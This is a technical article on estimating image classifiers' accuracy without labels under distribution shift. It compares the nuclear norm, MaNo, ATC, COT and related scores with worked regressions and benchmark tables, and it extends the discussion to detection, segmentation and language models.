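The 2023 paper tested the nuclear norm on subsamples of ImageNet-C. The score's rank correlation with accuracy stayed above 0.970, but even the smallest subsamples had about ten images per class. When there are fewer images than classes, the nuclear norm is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{Kn}$, and the score can reach 1 only if the classifier assigns every image to a different class.

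The table shows the effect of this for 1,000 equally common classes and randomly drawn test images. The perfect classifier is certain of every answer, and the collapsed one is certain that every image belongs to the same class.

| Images | Perfect classifier | Collapsed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.032 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.032 |

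The perfect classifier's score is lowest when there are as many images as classes, because the class counts are uneven by chance and this lowers the score as if the predictions were at fault. In much smaller samples, most images belong to different classes, so the score is higher. With a single image, the nuclear norm is the length of one row, so it measures only confidence.

A line fitted on sets of 50,000 images would badly underestimate a good classifier's accuracy on a set of 1,000. Cutting the labelled test sets to the size of the new one before fitting the line corrects this. Average confidence and MaNo largely avoid the bias, though both are noisier on small samples.

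### Missing classes and missing probabilities

Both the nuclear norm and MaNo rely on the assumption that the source and target contain the same classes. This assumption can fail in two ways.

The nuclear norm score can be low even for an accurate classifier if the target lacks some of the source classes. ImageNet-R contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet contains 113. If those classes were equally common, a perfect and fully certain classifier with 1,000 outputs would score √0.2, or 0.45, on ImageNet-R and 0.34 on ObjectNet. Deng and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the logits of the shared classes, which requires knowing which classes are present.

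That step also makes the task easier. On ObjectNet it removes 887 possible wrong answers, so accuracy can rise along with the score, but not necessarily in the proportion given by the fitted line. For MaNo, fewer classes can also change which formula the switch selects.

The opposite case, in which the target contains classes that the network never learned, is more serious. The network can't classify such an image correctly, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. If 20% of the images show unknown classes, accuracy can't exceed 80%. The scores will reflect this only if the predictions for those images are uncertain or concentrated in a few classes. If the predictions are confident and spread evenly across the known classes, all the scores can be as high as for a perfect classifier. COT matches predictions only to labels of known classes, so a confident wrong answer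 may add nothing to its error estimate.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag images of unseen classes so that the network can decline to classify them. Removing the flagged images before computing the score may leave an easier test set than the one the user wants to evaluate, because many detectors also rely on confidence or logits. They may discard difficult images of known classes and keep images of unseen classes that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

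The scores also fail when a network's owner withholds its probabilities. Deng and colleagues list the need for full softmax outputs as a practical constraint, since many commercial services don't provide them. If a service returns only the predicted class, the user can build a matrix of ones and zeros, but average confidence is then 1 and MaNo is at its maximum on every test set. The nuclear norm still varies, because it becomes the sum of the square roots of the class counts. But it then measures only dispersity, so it is most vulnerable to unequal classes.

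## Can the scores give an accuracy figure or pick the best model?

Sorting unlabelled test sets by score is enough to find which is hardest for a network. Xie and colleagues give this as one practical use of MaNo, for example when deciding which data to label next. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs an accuracy figure, such as 65%, and neither the nuclear norm nor MaNo is an accuracy. Choosing between classifiers raises a different problem, because the scores then come from different networks.

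### From a score to a percentage

Converting a score into an accuracy figure requires a regression. One computes the network's score and true accuracy on several labelled test sets and fits a line through the points. The line then gives an estimated accuracy for a new, unlabelled set from its score.

Suppose an engineer blurs a labelled test set to five degrees and gets these (invented) results:

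| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 69% | 55% | 46% | 32% |

The mean score is 0.70 and the mean accuracy 56%. With $s_m$ for the scores and $a_m$ for the accuracies in percent, the least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_m (s_m-\bar s)(a_m-\bar a)}{\sum_m (s_m-\bar s)^2} = \frac{11.5}{0.10} = 115,$$

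and the line is $\hat a = 115\,s - 24.5$. If a set of new photographs scores 0.65, the estimate is about 50%.

The line fits the five copies well, with an R² of 0.994, and misses them by 1.2 percentage points on average. But with only five copies to fit, a 95% prediction interval for the new set's accuracy would run from about 45% to 56%, even if the new set scattered around the line as the copies do, with normally distributed errors.

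That interval also assumes that the new shift follows the same line as the blur. If the network makes confident, evenly spread mistakes on the new photographs, they could score 0.65 with an accuracy of 35%, and one couldn't detect this from the five points. The line also can't be extended far beyond the data, since it would give an accuracy of −1.5% at a score of 0.20. Deng and colleagues apply a probit transformation to both axes, which keeps the estimates between 0% and 100% but doesn't ensure that a new shift follows the line.

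So the method does need labels, although the score doesn't. Corrupted copies of a labelled test set need no new labelling, because corrupting an image doesn't change its label. Xie and colleagues suggest making such copies when no other suitable test sets are available. The user then needs labelled source data, as with ATC and DoC, and much more computation. Fitting a line on ImageNet-C takes 95 runs over 50,000 images, or 4.75 million predictions, and every network needs its own line. ATC needs one run over the source data. Not needing source labels is therefore an advantage of the nuclear norm and MaNo only for ranking, unless the user has other labelled test sets.

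### Errors in percentage points

In an appendix to the MaNo paper, Xie and colleagues fitted lines on 90% of each benchmark's test sets and estimated accuracy on the remaining 10%. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over their three residual networks.

| Benchmark | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 3.34 | 2.92 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
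| TinyImageNet-C | 3.30 | 4.07 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-C | 3.31 | 2.93 | 3.32 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| Entity-13 | 5.13 | 5.56 | 1.92 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| Entity-30 | 4.32 | 4.57 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 1.07 |
| Living-17 | 3.65 | 2.60 | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Nonliving-26 | 2.94 | 3.55 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 1.53 |
| Office-Home | 1.82 | 9.60 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 3.07 |
| DomainNet | 4.56 | 8.14 | 7.22 | 5.19 | 4.63 |

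MaNo has the smallest error on the first seven benchmarks, all of corrupted images. An average error near one point would be good enough for most purposes, but this split is an easy test. Each corruption appears at five severities, and a random held-out tenth of the sets will almost never include all five. The line is therefore nearly always fitted to sets that include the same corruption at another severity, so the estimate is an interpolation.

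MaNo's lead disappears on the two benchmarks with natural shifts. COT, average confidence and the nuclear norm all have smaller errors on Office-Home, and average confidence is slightly ahead on DomainNet. These rows rest on very few held-out test sets. Office-Home almost certainly has twelve test sets per network, so the held-out tenth is about one, and DomainNet probably supplies three. The DomainNet errors also fit poorly with the correlations from the same paper, which would imply typical errors about 1.8 times as large for average confidence as for MaNo, not slightly smaller. The few held-out sets probably weren't typical of the rest. The table omits PACS, where MaNo had its largest advantage in R² over the nuclear norm.

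A harder test applies the line fitted on ImageNet-C to ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' photographs, with ten new corruptions added. These include warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image, and their designers chose them to look unlike the old ones. MaNo stayed close to the line. Because both the photographs and the corruptions were new, a failure could have come from either, so Xie and colleagues also applied the ten corruptions to ImageNet's original validation photographs. MaNo again gave better estimates than the other scores. This is good evidence that its line carries over to unfamiliar corruptions, but only for a ResNet18, and MaNo follows accuracy less closely with some other architectures.

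### Estimates without a line

Average confidence, DoC, ATC and COT can be read directly as accuracies, but the errors are then usually larger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such methods in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, using networks trained on ten image datasets, with several random seeds and at different stages of training. Over 18 groups of shifted test sets, the mean absolute error was 12.30 points for average confidence, 12.70 for DoC, 8.45 for ATC, 7.65 for COT and 6.72 for COTT, the thresholded version of COT.

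The kind of shift mattered a great deal. These are the averages over the four BREEDS benchmarks:

| Shift | Average confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Natural | 20.2 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

A line fitted on corrupted sets can correct a consistent ten-point overestimate. If the overestimate grows to twenty points on natural data, the line would still leave about ten points of error. The comparison didn't include the nuclear norm or MaNo, so it doesn't show how much their lines would differ between corrupted and natural data.

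The same paper proposes FRAP, which blends CLIP's predictions with the network's own. For each image, it measures how well the network's prediction agrees with the blend, then counts the images whose agreement is above a threshold fitted on labelled source data. Its average error was 6.53 points, only slightly below COTT's. When random predictions replaced CLIP's, the error rose to 8.10, still lower than ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the fitted threshold and the network's own outputs, and less from CLIP's predictions.

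### Ranking 270 networks

One can choose a network for an unlabelled test set by ranking the candidates on the same score. This avoids fitting a line for each network, but assumes that score and accuracy are related in the same way for all of them.

Deng and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark on three groups of models. The ImageNet group had 180 public networks and 90 vision-language models such as CLIP, and the CIFAR-10 group had 65 networks. The third group, WILDS, is named after a collection of real-world shifts. It had 45 networks for finding tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17), 66 for identifying 182 kinds of animal in wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), and a set of public DomainNet models. The table gives Spearman's ρ between score and true performance, averaged over each group's test sets, with signs set so that higher is better.

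| Score | ImageNet, 6 test sets | CIFAR-10, 4 test sets | WILDS, 3 test sets | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| Information maximisation | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 | 0.677 |
| MaNo | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
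| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Class entropy | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 | 0.529 |

The nuclear norm has the highest mean, but ATC ranks the networks better on seven of the thirteen test sets, including ImageNet-V2, where its ρ is 0.994 against 0.939 for the nuclear norm and 0.566 for MaNo. ATC has a lower mean because it ranks the networks very poorly on some of the other sets. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest Gaussian noise, its ρ is 0.220, against 0.939 for the nuclear norm. On the tissue slides, the values are 0.111 and 0.772.

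The unlabelled images may contribute little to ATC's success on ImageNet-V2. ATC's threshold reproduces each network's source accuracy, so without any shift it would rank the networks by that accuracy. ImageNet-V2 closely repeats the original collection procedure, and a network that does well on the old photographs usually does well on the new ones. DoC also starts from source accuracy, and it reaches 0.988. The benchmark doesn't include source accuracy itself as a predictor, so one can't tell how much either method adds to a ranking that anyone with labelled source data already has.

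Heavy noise breaks this link, because some networks tolerate it far better than others. Confidence is then almost no help in ranking the networks, with a ρ of 0.049 for average confidence and 0.186 for MaNo. CTD, which only counts how many images fall in each predicted class, reaches 0.959. The networks evidently differ in how far their predictions collapse into a few classes, and that difference alone ranks them almost correctly by accuracy.

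The wildlife photographs show the reverse, because some species are far more common than others. Class entropy has a ρ of −0.415 and information maximisation −0.190, so networks with more evenly spread predictions tend to be worse. MaNo has the highest ρ of the twelve scores at 0.931, followed by average confidence at 0.912, and the nuclear norm is still at 0.876. Deng and colleagues measured performance on this dataset by macro-F1, which gives each species the same weight, so these are correlations with macro-F1 rather than ordinary accuracy.

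MaNo has two problems of its own when the networks differ. Its quadratic formula depends on the absolute level of the logits, and it normalises two networks differently if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Average confidence has neither problem but does no better overall, so the main difficulty is more likely to be that some networks are more overconfident than others, which affects both scores.

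Some of the CIFAR-10 figures need checking because values were probably copied from one row to another. Average confidence, negative entropy, ATC and the energy score each have exactly the same ρ on the CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 test sets, while the scores that depend on the spread of predictions have a different ρ on each.

A high ρ also doesn't guarantee a good choice, because ρ measures agreement across the whole ranking and a user needs only the top. Suppose a score ranked 270 networks perfectly except that it reversed the order of the best ten. Its ρ would be 0.9999, but the network it ranked first would be the tenth best. Deng and colleagues therefore also report a weighted form of Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which gives more weight to the top places. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and WILDS, the weighted τ is 0.901, 0.837 and 0.747 for the nuclear norm, and 0.916, 0.822 and 0.391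 for ATC. The two methods are in the same order on ImageNet as with ρ. Neither statistic measures how many points of accuracy a user would lose by taking the top-scored network instead of the best one.

### Learning the relation from other networks

Pham and colleagues try to avoid both fitting a separate line for each network and using a single relation for all of them. Their MetaEvaluator is a small neural network trained on many pairs of a reference model and a shifted dataset, for which the true accuracy is known. Its inputs are three measures of how far the model's internal features on the new data lie from those on its training data, and a short vector that describes the model. For a new model, they adjust only this vector, using labelled datasets already at hand, which takes one to two minutes.

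On five image classifiers outside the reference pool, MetaEvaluator had a mean absolute error of 3.76 points, against 16.55 for DoC and 17.49 for ATC. The comparison favours MetaEvaluator because it was trained on datasets with artificial shifts of the same kind as those in the test, while DoC and ATC used only source data. A fairer comparison is with a method that finds the labelled datasets most similar to the new one and averages the model's known accuracy on them. That method's error was 10.18 points. Learning across models therefore seems to help, but it requires access to internal features and a large amount of labelled, shifted data.

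### Detection and segmentation

Deng and colleagues list object detection among the tasks that their scores don't directly cover. A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and names each object. The number of boxes varies, and a missed object produces no output, so the outputs don't naturally form a matrix with one row per example.

The regression step carries over more easily to object detection. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) fit a line to estimate mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of how well a detector finds, names and places objects. Detectors first propose many overlapping boxes, then keep only the most confident one in each group. Their score, PCR, compares each kept box with the discarded boxes around it. If the kept box has low confidence and the discarded boxes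 cluster tightly around it, the detector has probably marked a spot with no object. A kept box is probably right if it and its neighbours all have high confidence. PCR measures these two patterns separately, and the regression gives each its own weight.

Their test is stricter than a random 90/10 split. For vehicles, they took ten datasets from different sources, fitted the line on altered copies of nine, and estimated mAP on the unaltered tenth. The root-mean-square error, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the images, was 9.27 points for average confidence, 9.17 for ATC and 4.61 for PCR. For pedestrians, the errors were 6.03, 6.62 and 3.57 points. The detectors' mAP on the corrupted copies ranged only from near 0% to 40%, so an error of nine points is large. PCR needs the candidate boxes and their confidences from before the discarding step, and a service that returns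 only finished detections would not supply them.

Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is closer to ordinary classification because each pixel has its own logits and could be a row of the prediction matrix. But the classes usually differ greatly in size. If a brain lesion covers 1% of a scan, a network that finds nothing is right on 99% of the pixels, so accuracy is of little use. The nuclear norm would also work poorly, for the same reason as in the example of 90 healthy and 10 ill patients.

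MOVAL, the tool from the skin-lesion study by Li and colleagues, estimates the F1 score instead, which for segmentation measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. After its class-by-class correction of the confidences, the estimated overlap for one class is

$$\hat F = \frac{2\sum_{i\in M}\hat p_i}{|M|+\sum_i \hat p_i},$$

where $M$ is the set of pixels that the network assigned to the class and $\hat p_i$ is the corrected probability that pixel $i$ belongs to it. Suppose the network marks 100 pixels as lesion with an average probability of 0.8, and the probabilities of all the unmarked pixels add up to 10. The estimate is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90), or 0.84.

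Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on brain, prostate and heart scans. For the brain, they trained on 88 cases from one scanner and tested on 565 from twelve others, and they also created artificial shifts. They report that MOVAL more than halved the estimation error of earlier methods on segmentation. It requires the logits of every pixel and a labelled source set, but not labelled shifted sets or a fitted line.

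In their classification results, the estimates were much less accurate for F1 and precision than for accuracy. Correcting each class separately reduced the average error from 6.64 to 5.81 points for accuracy, from 21.25 to 13.95 for F1, and from 31.23 to 26.99 for precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right. An estimate that is 27 points off would be of little use in a clinic. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data*, use a second model for the same purpose, the general medical segmenter UniverSeg.

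### Language models

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions could in principle supply a prediction matrix. Each question with four options would give a row of four probabilities, one for each of the answers A, B, C and D. Shuffling the options makes the right answer equally likely to be any letter, which gives the nuclear norm the balanced classes it needs. A model that kept answering A would then get a low score.

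*CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates whether a guardrail, a classifier that screens text for unsafe content, has reached the right verdict. It leaves some language-model methods out of its probability comparison because standard interfaces generally don't return probabilities for arbitrary candidate answers. Where probabilities were available, they were poorly calibrated. On 13 datasets that the estimators had not seen, even the best combination of estimator and guardrail had a calibration error of 0.206, so confidence and accuracy typically differed by about 20 percentage points.

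Free-text answers have no fixed classes, so dispersity has no obvious meaning for them, but uncertainty still does. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses the entropy of a language model's predictions as it writes out its solution to a mathematics or science problem. A second model is trained on a few labelled benchmarks to convert these entropies into a probability that the answer is right. The average of these probabilities over an unseen benchmark is the accuracy estimate. In one of the paper's main tests, the labelled data are GSM8K and OlympiadBench, which are at opposite ends of the difficulty range. The method needs the model's token probabilities and labelled questions from other benchmarks.

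Pham and colleagues go furthest in avoiding probabilities. They applied MetaEvaluator to models that translate questions into database queries. For five of these models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they used only the text of the answers. A separate language encoder turned each answer into a vector, which replaced the model's internal features. The mean absolute error was 4.71 points, compared with 3.66 for other models whose internal features were available. They also list errors of 17.92 points for ATC and 16.84 for DoC in the text-only test, but both methods are defined using confidences, which the text doesn't contain, so those figures must come from adapted versions.
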